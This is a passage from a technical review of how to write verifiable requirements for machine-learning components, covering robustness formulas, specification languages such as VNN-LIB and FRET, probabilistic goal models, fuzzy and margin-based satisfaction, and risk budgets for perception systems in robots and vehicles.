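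Writing out the formula also exposes ambiguities in prose definitions, including Kawamoto's, which seems to apply the probability bound to each perturbed image separately. The classifier is either right or wrong about a given image, so its probability of being right is 0 or 1, and a bound of 0.9 would require it to be right about every image. The formula applies the bound to the dataset as a whole, so it allows some failures.

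The order of the operators also matters. For example, T might be a filter that removes noise from images before they reach the classifier. Kawamoto writes this kind of defence with Δ_T in front of K, which means the filter runs first and the attacker then perturbs the filtered images. In a car, the attacker would normally act before the filter, so K should come before Δ_T. A filter could meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

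The operator ⊃ prevents vacuous satisfaction by making the recall formula false for a dataset without pedestrians. The same rule applies inside K, so if ε is large enough to make every pedestrian unrecognisable, one of the perturbed datasets contains no pedestrians and the robustness formula is false even for a perfect classifier.

Milder perturbations can also lower recall by removing images from the count. Suppose an attacker can fool the classifier on ten of 100 pedestrian images and make another 40 unrecognisable to people. If the attacker does both, the classifier detects 50 of the remaining 60 pedestrians. Its recall is then 0.83, which makes the formula false even though the attacker can fool the classifier on only ten images.

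Kawamoto offers no tool and leaves the checking algorithms to future work. Formulas without K are easy to check on a finite dataset by going through the rows and counting. Formulas with K cover too many datasets to check this way, often infinitely many. There is a shortcut in the common case where ε is too small to change what a person sees. The worst dataset is then the one in which the attacker has fooled the classifier wherever possible, so the robustness formula is true exactly when at least 90% of the pedestrian images are locally robust with the correct label. Existing neural-network verifiers can attempt that check one image at a time.

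### No formula over pixels says "pedestrian"

The letter h stands for whatever a person would answer, and Kawamoto acknowledges that such formulas have no mathematical definition in image recognition. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They think writing specifications for such components is hard, and "perhaps even impossible" for some tasks.

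Xie and colleagues use stop signs to explain why. A formula would have to capture every possible position, shape and orientation of a sign in terms of pixels, and anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector instead of machine learning. This argument is slightly overstated, because a definition might be too slow to run in a car and still serve as a standard for testing. However, nobody has such a definition for pedestrians, even a slow one.

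Learned components whose inputs are measurements don't have this problem. The oldest benchmark in neural-network verification, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network's five inputs include the distance, angle and speed of an approaching aircraft. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Engineers can write this requirement as a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the output.

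For images, labelled data usually substitutes for a definition. A label gives the correct answer for one image, and local robustness requires the same answer for nearby images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) shows that verifying the neighbourhood of every training image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, would cover none of the test images. Two images of the same digit always differ by considerably more than 0.05 in at least one pixel, and 0.05 was the largest per-pixel change (ε) allowed in a 2021 verification competition.

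### Borrowing the definition from a network

One response is to let another network supply the missing concept. Xie and colleagues train a network g to recognise stop signs and use it to state a requirement on the network f that drives the car:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

A verifier can then try to prove this for every possible image. The proof would be valuable if g were good, because f could miss only signs that g also misses. If g has a recall of 0.99 over some distribution, f has a recall of at least 0.99 over the same one. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies could publish networks like g. A regulator could then test g thoroughly once, and every manufacturer could verify its own network against it.

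Somebody still has to verify g, which has no more of a formal specification than f had. Tests can estimate g's recall, but then the guarantee for f is only as good as those tests. The requirement also forces f to copy g's false alarms. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, f has to brake for the balloon, and a better network that correctly ignores it fails. The requirement would also pass a car that brakes constantly. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design. This should reduce the errors that the two networks share, but it can't show that none remain.

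Xie and colleagues' experiments are a demonstration on very small networks, with at most 35 neurons in a hidden layer and traffic-sign images of 16 by 16 pixels. In one test, f had to output a class whenever g detected it. All the traffic-sign networks passed, while every completed check on the digit networks found a counterexample. Xie and colleagues attribute the passes to the low resolution. The test would also pass if g never detected anything, so anyone who builds on this result should count how often g detects the class.

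A more convincing use of a second network is to limit which inputs the requirement covers. Xie and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input but does so badly when the input is unfamiliar. They ignore images that it reproduces badly. The verifier's counterexamples looked like random noise without this filter, but the published ones found with it looked like digits, so engineers can act on them.

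Geng and colleagues instead derive the specification from neuron activations in the network under test. Each neuron in their networks is either active or inactive for a given image. For each digit, they define an activation pattern that lists the neurons active in at least 99% of the training images and those inactive in at least 99%. They used a verifier to prove that every possible input with the pattern for "1" is classified as "1". That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%.

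The threshold of 99% is a compromise. Adding up Geng and colleagues' counts for the ten digits gives these totals for the 10,000 test images:

| Threshold | Images that fit their own digit's pattern | Times an image fits another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 778 | 0 |

A lower threshold adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images fit it. Not all of the 78% coverage at the 99% threshold is verified, because for the digit 9 the verifier found an input that fits the pattern but is classified as "4".

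Activation patterns could be useful while a system is running, because the software can check each new image against the verified pattern with little computation and pass any image that doesn't fit to a person or a backup system. But using a pattern from the network under test as a standard of correctness is circular. If a network has learned to classify certain sevens as "1", those sevens may well share the pattern for "1", and the proof would still succeed. Geng and colleagues show a test image labelled "7" for which their verified pattern gives "1". They blame the data, and the digit may look like a 1, but the pattern can't show whether the label or the network is right. Retraining also changes the neurons, so engineers would need new patterns and new proofs for each version.

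### Doing without the definition

Engineers often know how two answers should be related without knowing what either should be. For example, if a bank's classifier refuses someone a loan, it should still refuse if that person's income falls. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents NOMOS, a language for such requirements. A k-safety property can be shown to be false by k runs taken together, and the loan requirement takes two. It is also a hyperproperty, which relates several runs or inputs, so no single run can show whether it holds. Robustness and some fairness requirements are hyperproperties too.

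The relations can be elaborate. One NOMOS requirement is a property of 20 runs of a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the Moon. The program plays ten games from a given starting position and ten from an easier one with a lower surface, using the same random numbers for both games in each pair. The easier position must not produce fewer successful landings than the original one.

NOMOS generates test cases instead of proofs. Christakis and colleagues wrote requirements for eight models, covering loans, criminal re-offending, digits, speech, hotel reviews and the lander. They found violations of 33 out of 52 requirements, counting each requirement once for every model it applied to. Many of these tests need no labels, so this is probably the easiest way to find mistakes where nobody can define the right answer.

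Relations alone can't show that a component works. A classifier that refuses every loan satisfies the loan requirement, and a constant answer also passes the published examples about re-offending, digits and hotel reviews. A good classifier can also break a strict relation, such as the requirement that if it recognises a blurred digit, it must also recognise the sharp original. A classifier that recognises 99% of sharp digits and 80% of blurred ones will probably recognise a few digits only when they are blurred. A realistic requirement would allow a small rate of violations, so it would again need a distribution.

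Seshia and colleagues avoid the concept in another way, by specifying only the whole system. For an autonomous car, Seshia's talk gives the requirement

G(distance to any object > Δ)

where Δ is a minimum safe distance. The formula mentions nothing that the neural network receives or returns. It also ignores mistakes that don't matter. In Seshia's example of an automatic braking system, one misclassified image was harmless in context and another was a real hazard, which a measure of accuracy would have counted equally.

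This is the best starting point of the four answers because it is closest to what the customer wants. It doesn't remove the undefined concept entirely, since someone must decide what counts as an object. A simulator has a list of every object and its position, but on a real road the list has to come from people or sensors, and perhaps from another learned detector. A car that stays parked in an empty garage also meets the requirement, so the car needs a second requirement to make progress.

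A company that supplies only the detector still needs something to test it against, and in aviation developers have to trace requirements at least to the component's boundary. Seshia and colleagues concede that a formal specification is useful for testing a component, but think a "likely specification", which software infers from examples of behaviour, could be enough. It is safer to derive the component's requirement from the system's, as the designers of the taxiing aid did when they turned a limit on missed signs per flight into a miss rate per image, which gives a requirement on recall over labelled images. Where labels are scarce, developers can add tests based on relations between inputs.

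### What specification languages can state

Requirements must also be in a format that verifiers can parse, usually VNN-LIB, which the annual neural-network verification competition uses. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and a separate ONNX file contains the network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the language's limits as of January 2025.

VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express the stop-sign requirement, which needs both f and g. It also could not express hyperproperties without special tooling. It had no way to refer to a dataset, and its variables could not represent whole images, so the one-line definition of local robustness took a couple of thousand lines for a small image.

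The language also had no formal semantics, which is a serious gap in a standard for formal verification. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies the query's constraints, so an engineer who wants to prove robustness has to negate the property and describe an input within ε of x that gets a different answer. If the verifier finds none, the network is robust at x. An engineer who forgets to negate the property describes a nearby input that gets the same answer. The verifier can then always return x itself, which a careless reader might take for a pass.

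Two newer languages address most of these problems. CAISAR allows several networks in one specification, connects to datasets and can translate its requirements for many verifiers. Vehicle has built-in quantifiers ("for every perturbation …"). It checks before verification that images and networks have matching sizes, and it can pass proven properties of a network to Agda, a system for writing proofs about the surrounding software. It connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

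VNN-LIB is based on linear arithmetic and cannot state a distribution, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe no probability operator in CAISAR or Vehicle. Their Vehicle example produces a separate true or false for each image in a dataset. Engineers can compare the share of images that pass with a threshold of 0.9, but the threshold is then outside the formal specification. Kawamoto's logic can state such a threshold but has no verifier. Some verifiers do calculate probabilities, including the one by Morettin and colleagues, and researchers have applied such tools to fairness in particular.

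A successful proof may also concern a slightly different network from the one in the car. Verifiers analyse the ONNX translation of the trained network, and ONNX has no formal semantics either. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence without a mathematical definition. Verifiers may also calculate with exact real numbers, whereas the software in the car rounds its results. A rounding error can change the answer for an image very close to the decision boundary. The requirement should therefore state that it applies to the deployed software, and engineers have to show separately that the proof holds for that software.

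## Giving a quality requirement a truth condition

The words "safe", "fair" and "timely" lack a truth condition, i.e. a rule that determines in every possible situation whether a requirement holds. People usually agree on whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, even though nobody can define one in terms of pixels. They agree much less on whether a system is safe, fair or timely.

Dictionary-style definitions don't supply one. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, define 35 qualities that matter to practitioners. Their definition of fairness is the ability "to operate in a fair and unbiased manner", which uses the word it is meant to explain. Safety is the absence of failures or conditions that make a system dangerous, which leaves "dangerous" undefined. Reliability does better, because they define it as the probability of running without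 failure for a given number of uses or length of time. An engineer only has to fill in the numbers and decide what counts as a failure. (The researchers wrote these definitions to sort qualities into groups, not to verify anything.)

The missing information depends on the word. "Timely" has an obvious quantity, time, but no threshold. "Safe" needs a list of harmful events and an acceptable probability for them. "Fair" is harder, because people disagree about which quantities to compare as well as how close they should be.

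### What practitioners do with these words

In the first of several papers under the same main title, Horkoff (2019) argued that machine learning forces engineers to rethink what software qualities mean, how they divide into sub-qualities and how they trade off against each other. Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) then interviewed ten practitioners for about half an hour each. Some didn't know the term "non-functional requirement" and could discuss the subject only after seeing an example list of software qualities. The interviewees named many qualities that mattered to them, but named few established ways to identify or measure them.

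Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023) added a wider survey. Practitioners found fairness and explainability difficult to measure because they couldn't easily put numbers on them, and they often lacked a baseline. Most defined qualities over the whole system, but the interviewees preferred to measure them on the trained network. This is risky because a car's safety, for example, also depends on its brakes and on how the software combines successive images, so measuring the network alone can't show that the car is safe.

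The problem probably persists. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports a survey from August and September 2025 in which 54.4% of participants either didn't know about quality attributes or had only read about them. But the survey had only 22 complete responses, from people the researchers chose from a few organisations. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

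### Softgoals

In the 1990s, Chung, Nixon, Yu and Mylopoulos accepted that a quality has no truth condition and developed a way to organise the argument about it instead. They set out this approach in their book *Non-Functional Requirements in Software Engineering* (2000). They call a quality such as "gentle" a softgoal, and say that a design "satisfices" a softgoal, rather than satisfying it outright, when the design is good enough. They took the word "satisfice" from the economist Herbert Simon.

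Developers draw a graph of softgoals and design choices and label each link to show how one affects the other. A choice can *make* a softgoal (satisfy it by itself), *help* it, *hurt* it or *break* it. For a robot that helps people dress, moving the arm slowly helps "gentle" but hurts "timely", while a faster camera helps "timely". "Timely" then has one weak argument for it and one weak argument against it. A developer has to decide which is stronger and record the decision, because the method doesn't calculate the result.

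The graph helps a team compare designs and remember why it chose one. It doesn't make the requirement verifiable, because two competent developers can weigh the same graph differently. Developers refine softgoals until they reach design choices that have truth conditions, such as "the arm moves at no more than 10 centimetres per second". A proof that the arm never exceeds this speed would show that the design has one feature that helps make the robot gentle, but not that the robot is gentle.

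Later researchers attached numbers to the contributions. In *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013) object that these numbers have no precise meaning in terms of what the system does, so nobody can measure them.

### Goals that hold in a stated share of cases

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde therefore consider only goals that a run of the system either satisfies or violates. A goal has the form "if C, then T", and its probability of satisfaction is the share of behaviours with C in which T also holds. They leave out behaviours without C because those would satisfy the goal vacuously. Their definition counts behaviours, so it is right only if all behaviours are equally likely or engineers weight them by how often they occur.

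Each goal has a required degree of satisfaction, which comes from a customer, a regulation or a standard, and an estimated probability of satisfaction, which comes from a model of what could go wrong. The severity of a violation is the required degree minus the estimated probability.

Engineers refine a goal into subgoals until they can assign each one to a single part of the system or its surroundings. They look for obstacles, which are conditions that can prevent a subgoal from holding. They estimate how often each obstacle occurs and how often it then does harm.

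For example, suppose the dressing robot must stop within one second of losing track of the user, in at least 95% of cases. Two obstacles could prevent this, and their probabilities are invented for this example.

| Obstacle | Occurs in | Makes the stop late | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network keeps reporting the user's old position | 4% of losses | half the time | 0.02 |
| the stop signal arrives late | 3% of losses | always | 0.03 |

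If the obstacles are independent, the robot stops in time with probability 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506, which just meets the requirement. Now suppose a larger goal, also required in 95% of cases, is that the robot stops in time and then alerts a carer within ten seconds. If the alert succeeds with probability 0.99, the larger goal holds with probability 0.9506 × 0.99, or about 0.941, which misses the requirement with a severity of about 0.009.

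A learned component fits into this scheme easily, because its error rate is the probability of an obstacle. Engineers can calculate how much a better network would help before they train one. In this example, even a perfect network would raise the probability of meeting the larger goal only to 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.960.

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's main example is an ambulance service. A standard makes "timely" measurable by requiring an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases.

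| Goal | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| allocate an ambulance within 1 minute | 0.98 |
| mobilise it within 2 more minutes | 0.989 |
| reach the scene within 11 more minutes | 0.957 |
| all three | 0.928 |

(The paper prints 0.984 in the second row, but its later results match 0.989.) The three obstacles to the drive are getting lost, a traffic jam and a breakdown. The service stays above 95% with any one of them but falls below it with any two. Engineers who want to reach the target by removing these obstacles therefore have to remove two.

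The 92.8% is a lower estimate, because a quick start can make up for a slow drive. An ambulance that leaves after one minute and drives for 12 arrives within 14 minutes, but the calculation counts it as a failure. The true figure could be above 95%, so Cailliau and van Lamsweerde go too far in concluding that the service as modelled can't meet the standard.

The estimate is also too optimistic because it assumes that the two conditions that lead to an ambulance getting lost are independent. An ambulance can get lost when it is in an unfamiliar area (20% of cases) and its satellite navigation isn't working (10%). The paper multiplies these to get 2%, and assumes that 95% of such ambulances get lost. If the navigation failed only in unfamiliar areas, perhaps because of poor reception there, both conditions would hold in 10% of cases, and the probability of arriving in time would fall from 92.8%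 to about 85.7%. Independence matters less when either obstacle alone is enough to cause failure. In the robot example, the probability of stopping in time is between 0.95 and 0.97 however the two obstacles overlap.

The estimates may be weak. In a second case study, on a carpooling service, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde required that 95% of ride requests end with the passenger at the destination. They estimated the probabilities of 63 basic obstacles from their own and colleagues' experience of carpooling, and calculated a success rate of 28%. That figure assumes no countermeasures and is only as reliable as these estimates. The ranking of obstacles is more informative. A driver getting lost (6%) lowered the success rate more than a traffic jam (10%), because a driver can get lost both on the way to the passenger and after picking them up.

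Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, later let experts state a margin of uncertainty with each estimate and carried the margins up to the top goal. This keeps the experts' uncertainty about their estimates separate from the probability that an obstacle occurs.

### Degrees of truth

A threshold separates cases that hardly differ. If an ambulance is timely only when it arrives within 14 minutes, one that takes 14 minutes and one second is not timely. Fuzzy logic avoids this abrupt change by letting a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For instance, "roughly 2" might have degree 1 at exactly 2 and fall in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, so that 2.25 is roughly 2 to degree 0.5. The curve that assigns these degrees is called the membership function.

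*RELAX* (Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) uses this idea in a requirements language for systems that adapt while they run. Engineers decide which "shall" statements the system must always satisfy and leave those unchanged. They may loosen the others with phrases such as AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE or AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO. They also record what the system would have to know about its surroundings and which sensors could provide that information.

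The main case study is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow who needs to drink enough. Sensors in her cups and taps help estimate how much she drinks, and sensors in her flowerpots account for the water she sometimes pours on the flowers from her cup. The original requirement set a minimum intake. The RELAX version requires the home to keep her intake as close as possible to the ideal during the day and still ensure the minimum before bedtime. The requirement to raise an alarm if Mary is inactive for too long stays strict, but the requirement to save energy becomes flexible so that the home can use more in an emergency.

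Whittle and colleagues say they didn't use probabilities because a probability distribution can show how likely something is to happen at each moment, but not whether a given moment is early enough. They are right, but fuzzy logic alone doesn't determine that either. RELAX fixes only the general shape of each membership function, for example that it peaks at the ideal and falls on both sides. Someone still has to choose how fast it falls. If the team wants a pass-or-fail verdict, it also has to decide what degree is acceptable, so it still needs a threshold.

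The formal version requires Mary's intake to be close to the ideal *eventually*. If engineers measure intake as a running total, a day on which she drinks 4 litres, twice the ideal, counts as perfect because the total passes through 2 litres. They have to use the total at bedtime instead. Whittle and colleagues had not implemented any techniques for analysing RELAX requirements.

### Margins

Signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies "always", "eventually" and "until" to measured quantities such as distance or speed. Later versions return a margin as well as a true-or-false verdict. The margin of "distance is at least 10 cm" is the distance minus 10 cm. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two conditions' margins.

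Suppose the dressing robot must always keep its gripper at least 10 cm from the user's face, and the distances in one run are 18, 13, 12 and 16 cm. The margins are 8, 3, 2 and 6 cm, so the requirement holds with a margin of 2 cm, the smallest of these. A negative margin would mean that it failed. The margin also shows how large the measurement errors could be without changing the result. If a learned component estimated these distances and each estimate was off by less than 2 cm, the requirement still held.

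Margins are difficult to combine when they have different units. Suppose the robot must also keep its force below 20 newtons, and the force peaks at 15. The margins are 2 for distance and 5 for force, so the combined margin is 2. If the engineers measure distance in millimetres, the distance margin becomes 20 and the combined margin becomes 5. The requirement is still met, but a designer trying to improve the worst margin would now work on force instead of distance. Engineers can reduce this problem by dividing each margin by an agreed scale, but they have to choose that scale too.

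### Telling degree, margin and probability apart

Mary's daily fluid intake shows how the three measures differ. Suppose her ideal is 2 litres and her minimum is 1.5. The *degree* measures how close a day's intake is to the ideal, falling linearly from 1 at 2 litres to 0 at 1 litre or 3 litres. The *margin* is the day's intake minus 1.5 litres. The *probability* is the long-run share of days on which she reaches the minimum. In home A she drinks 1.6 litres every day. In home B she drinks 2 litres on nine days out of ten and 1 litre on the other.

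| | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average margin | +0.1 litres | +0.4 litres |
| Worst margin | +0.1 litres | −0.5 litres |
| Probability of reaching the minimum | 1 | 0.9 |

Home B looks better on the two averages, but Mary drinks too little there on one day in ten and never does in home A.

An engineer who reads home A's degree of 0.6 as a probability will think that Mary falls short on 40% of days. If the engineer reads home B's probability of 0.9 as a degree, every day will seem nearly right, and they will overlook the days when Mary is half a litre below the minimum.

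Probabilities and degrees of satisfaction also combine differently. If two independent requirements each hold with probability 0.6, both hold with probability 0.36. If each is instead satisfied to degree 0.6, fuzzy logic usually assigns their conjunction the lower of the two degrees, which is 0.6. If engineers put degrees into a goal model that multiplies probabilities, the results will be meaningless.

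Engineers can't work out a probability from a margin unless they know how much the quantity varies. If Mary's intake averages 1.6 litres and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 litres, she reaches the minimum on about 84% of days. With a standard deviation of 0.5 litres, she reaches it on about 58%, although the average margin is 0.1 litres in both cases. A larger margin also isn't always better. If she drinks 2.6 litres, the margin is 1.1 litres but the degree is only 0.4.

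For a safety limit, engineers should normally state a probability over runs and use the margin by which each run meets the limit to find the runs that come closest to failing. Degrees of satisfaction suit preferences that a system may trade against each other, such as saving energy.

### Formalising the requirements of a dressing robot

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues gave truth conditions to a set of requirements for a dressing robot. They started with 146 requirements in ordinary English, drawn from an analysis of hazards such as the user moving into the robot's path. They translated these requirements into FRETISH and ended with 117 different ones.

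The number of requirements fell because many had the same meaning, although others had to be split. One required the robot to track the user's position, warn them at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. It became three requirements, one of which was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing.

An expert on the dressing robot supplied the missing numbers, drawing on experience with laboratory experiments. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in others. A "high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. Discussions with this expert took about ten hours over ten weeks, or roughly four minutes per original requirement. The aerospace engineers at RTX had needed far longer for each of theirs.

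The formulas reflect further decisions. They express the 30-second limit as 30 steps, which is right only if each step lasts one second. They treat "accuracy" as a requirement to detect collisions when they are possible, and they don't restrict false alarms.

The 0.9 has a more serious problem. The generated formula is

P≥1[G(potential collision → P≥0.9[collision detected])]

The requirement's timing is "immediately", so the inner P covers one state, in which the label is either true or false. The 0.9 therefore has no effect, and the formula requires the robot to detect every possible collision. A detector that catches 90% of them, which the expert apparently considered good enough, would fail. Allowing the robot one more step to respond would make the bound meaningful.

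Chakraborty and colleagues then checked whether the requirements were realisable, meaning that a single implementation could satisfy them all. FRET splits the requirements into connected groups and passes these to a solver. Among the safety requirements, the solver crashed on one group, ran out of time on two and found four groups that no implementation could satisfy from the first time step. Three other categories of requirements had similar errors. Chakraborty and colleagues trace most of the errors to missing assumptions about the robot's starting state.

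The check also found a real contradiction. One requirement made the robot confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. Two others made it use several means of communication before confirming if the spoken command was incomplete or the room was noisy. The robot can't do both when a command is ambiguous and the room is noisy. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a new wording and repeated the check, but they don't report whether the new wording removed the contradiction.

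Realisability checking in FRET treats every probability bound as a certainty, which can produce false conflicts. "Greet the user by name with probability at least 0.6" and "greet the user without a name with probability at least 0.3" are compatible, but they contradict each other when both are treated as certain. The conflict over confirming commands is real, because in a state where the robot must confirm at once, its probability of using another means of communication first is zero. The researchers also checked each category separately, so they could have missed conflicts between, say, a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

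Formalising Probability Requirements and Quality Requirements for Learning-Enabled Systems lists other limits. The work was a single case study, and the researchers didn't record how many points needed clarification or how much the answers changed the formulas. FRET also couldn't express how some qualities depend on each other, for example that a "correct" value must also be "valid" and "accurate".

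The translation into formulas lost some meaning. One requirement was that the robot listen for the user's voice while giving audio feedback, and another was that it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same formula, which requires the feedback to stop once the robot detects speech. A robot that never listens satisfies this formula vacuously, because it never detects speech.

### Proving the number instead of the quality

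Proving that the dressing robot corrects a problem within 30 seconds does not prove that the correction is timely, because someone whose arm is twisted in a sleeve may find 30 seconds far too long. The proof can even make matters worse, because a reader who sees "timely: verified" will probably not ask why the limit was set at 30 seconds.

The usual reply is that the choice already existed and formalisation makes it visible. Before the translation, one programmer might have read "timely" as two seconds and another as a minute without anyone noticing. Once the number is written down, others can test it. For example, if the robot detected 90% of possible collisions, each independently, it would detect ten in a row only about 35% of the time. Anyone can do that calculation and object that 0.9 isn't a high level of accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly value formalisation because it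 makes assumptions precise enough to challenge, and they warn that a grammatical requirement isn't necessarily correct.

The reply is right, but it works only if somebody challenges the number. Two experts, one on the robot and one on FRET, reviewed every formula and did not catch the inert 0.9. The reason for a number also needs to be written beside it. Reading "30 seconds, because one expert thought so after laboratory trials" could prompt someone to ask a useful question about frail users at home, which "30 seconds" alone would not. Engineers can also test the threshold by asking people who have used the robot which delays they found acceptable.

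It also helps to report the value the system achieves along with the verdict, because a pass alone is useful only to people who accept the threshold. If the robot corrects 99% of problems within 12 seconds, a carer who thinks 30 seconds is too long can still judge whether the robot is good enough.

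## Safety as a bound on risk

Safety has had numerical limits for longer than any other quality requirement. But the word has two technical meanings, and papers on learned components sometimes use both.

### Two meanings of "safety"

In logic, a safety property states that something bad never happens. Under the general definition that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave in 1985, a run that breaks the property does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, so a run that has not yet satisfied it still could. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this logical meaning of safety in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, where they restrict their method to formulas that a finite run can show to be false.

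In engineering, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

| Requirement | Safety property in logic | Concerns safety in engineering |
|---|---|---|
| The log never contains more than 1,000 entries | yes | no |
| The dressing robot eventually releases a trapped arm | no | yes |
| The car always stays more than 5 metres from the obstacle | yes | yes |
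| The robot causes harm at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour on average | no | yes |

No recording of the robot holding someone's arm, however long, can show that the robot violated the second requirement, because it might let go a moment later. Adding a two-second deadline makes the requirement a safety property in the logical sense. The last requirement limits an average over many runs, so a single run in which somebody gets hurt does not violate it.

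The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) call their requirement a safety property but also "co-safe", which means that a finite run can show that it is met. Their example requires a car to stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian. A finite run can only show that this requirement is violated, since another pedestrian may always appear. The difference disappears if every run has a fixed length, because every requirement can then be decided by the end of the run.

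### From a risk budget to a miss rate

Suppose a delivery robot may cause harm at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. It encounters a person in its path 0.1 times per hour, and one in ten of the people it misses comes to harm. If it misses a fraction m of them, it causes 0.1 × m × 0.1 harms per hour on average, so

0.1 × m × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁷, which gives m ≤ 10⁻⁵

The robot may therefore miss one person in 100,000. The arithmetic is trivial, but each number in it hides an assumption.

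| Assumption | How it could fail | New limit on m |
|---|---|---|
| misses can use the whole budget | unnecessary braking uses half of it | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| the robot has 0.1 encounters per hour | it moves to a street with one per hour | 10⁻⁶ |
| one miss in ten causes harm | the people it misses are the least able to step aside, and half are harmed | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| the robot always stops for people it detects | its driving software fails for one detected person in 100,000, with the same consequences | 0 |

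The third assumption is the most dangerous, because engineers may estimate the wrong quantity. Suppose they estimate how often harm would result if the robot ignored a person chosen at random. Nine in ten encounters happen by day, when one ignored person in 18 would be harmed. At night, one in two would be harmed, so the average is one in ten. But if the detector misses people only at night, half of its misses cause harm, and a detector that meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ causes five times the permitted harm.

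False alarms also need a share of the risk budget, and *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) classes them separately from errors that make a dangerous situation look safe. If false alarms receive half the budget, and one unnecessary stop in 1,000 injures somebody, the robot may make only one unnecessary stop in 20,000 hours. This limit has to be per hour because a false alarm can happen without an encounter.

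It may also be better to start by improving the driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) rather than the detector. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calculates the probability of a serious accident over a mission when both the perception and the driving policy can fail. With the failure rates it assumes, the driving policy affects this probability most, because the car usually detects the hazard correctly and the policy then has to handle it.

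The calculation doesn't require encounters to be independent, because averages add up even when misses cluster. A fleet that harms nobody for years and then ten people on one foggy night could therefore meet the budget. If that is unacceptable, a second requirement is needed to limit the harm in a single event. A bruise and a death also count equally against the budget, so engineers usually set a separate budget for each level of severity.

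### Who sets the budget

In aviation, regulators set the bound on risk. Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, a "hazardous" failure condition may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour on average, and a "catastrophic" one at most 10⁻⁹ times.

Road vehicle manufacturers have more discretion. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, the strictest being 10⁻⁸ per hour, but these targets do not cover a network that fails to recognise a pedestrian while its hardware is working correctly. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, and leaves the manufacturer to define and justify an acceptable level of risk. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles but does not prescribe a general miss rate.

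Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) complain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that standards and guidelines offer only high-level principles. Aviation rules for machine learning are still developing. EASA, the European regulator, opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025.

Bensalem and colleagues equate a classifier's error rate, over the inputs that occur in use, with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The standard's strictest band for this measure runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, so the robot's limit of 10⁻⁵ is at the strict end of that band. The comparison is only rough, because the standard uses this measure for functions that are needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, while the robot's detector is needed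 every ten hours.

They also divide the error into parts, which helps show whether a target is attainable. More training can bring a network closer to the best one with the same architecture, and a different architecture can bring it closer to the best possible classifier. But even the best classifier makes some errors if the inputs don't determine the answer. For example, if glare hides the person from the camera throughout one encounter in 10,000, no network that relies on this camera alone can reach a miss rate of 10⁻⁵. The engineers would need another sensor or a robot that slows down in glare.

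### Dividing the budget among scenarios

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) note in *The missing link* that an earlier template for safety arguments includes two sample claims: that a car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

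Their own template starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. A car waiting to turn left, for instance, might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle for long enough to pull out in front of it. A pattern can also set a threshold for accumulated errors, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of images, so that isolated or distant misses don't count.

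The budget for a pattern is the product of how often the scenario occurs, how likely the errors are in that scenario, and how often they lead to a crash. Suppose the budget for left turns is 4 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, the car makes 0.02 such turns per hour, and half of the hazardous error sequences end in a crash. Such a sequence may then occur in at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ of the turns.

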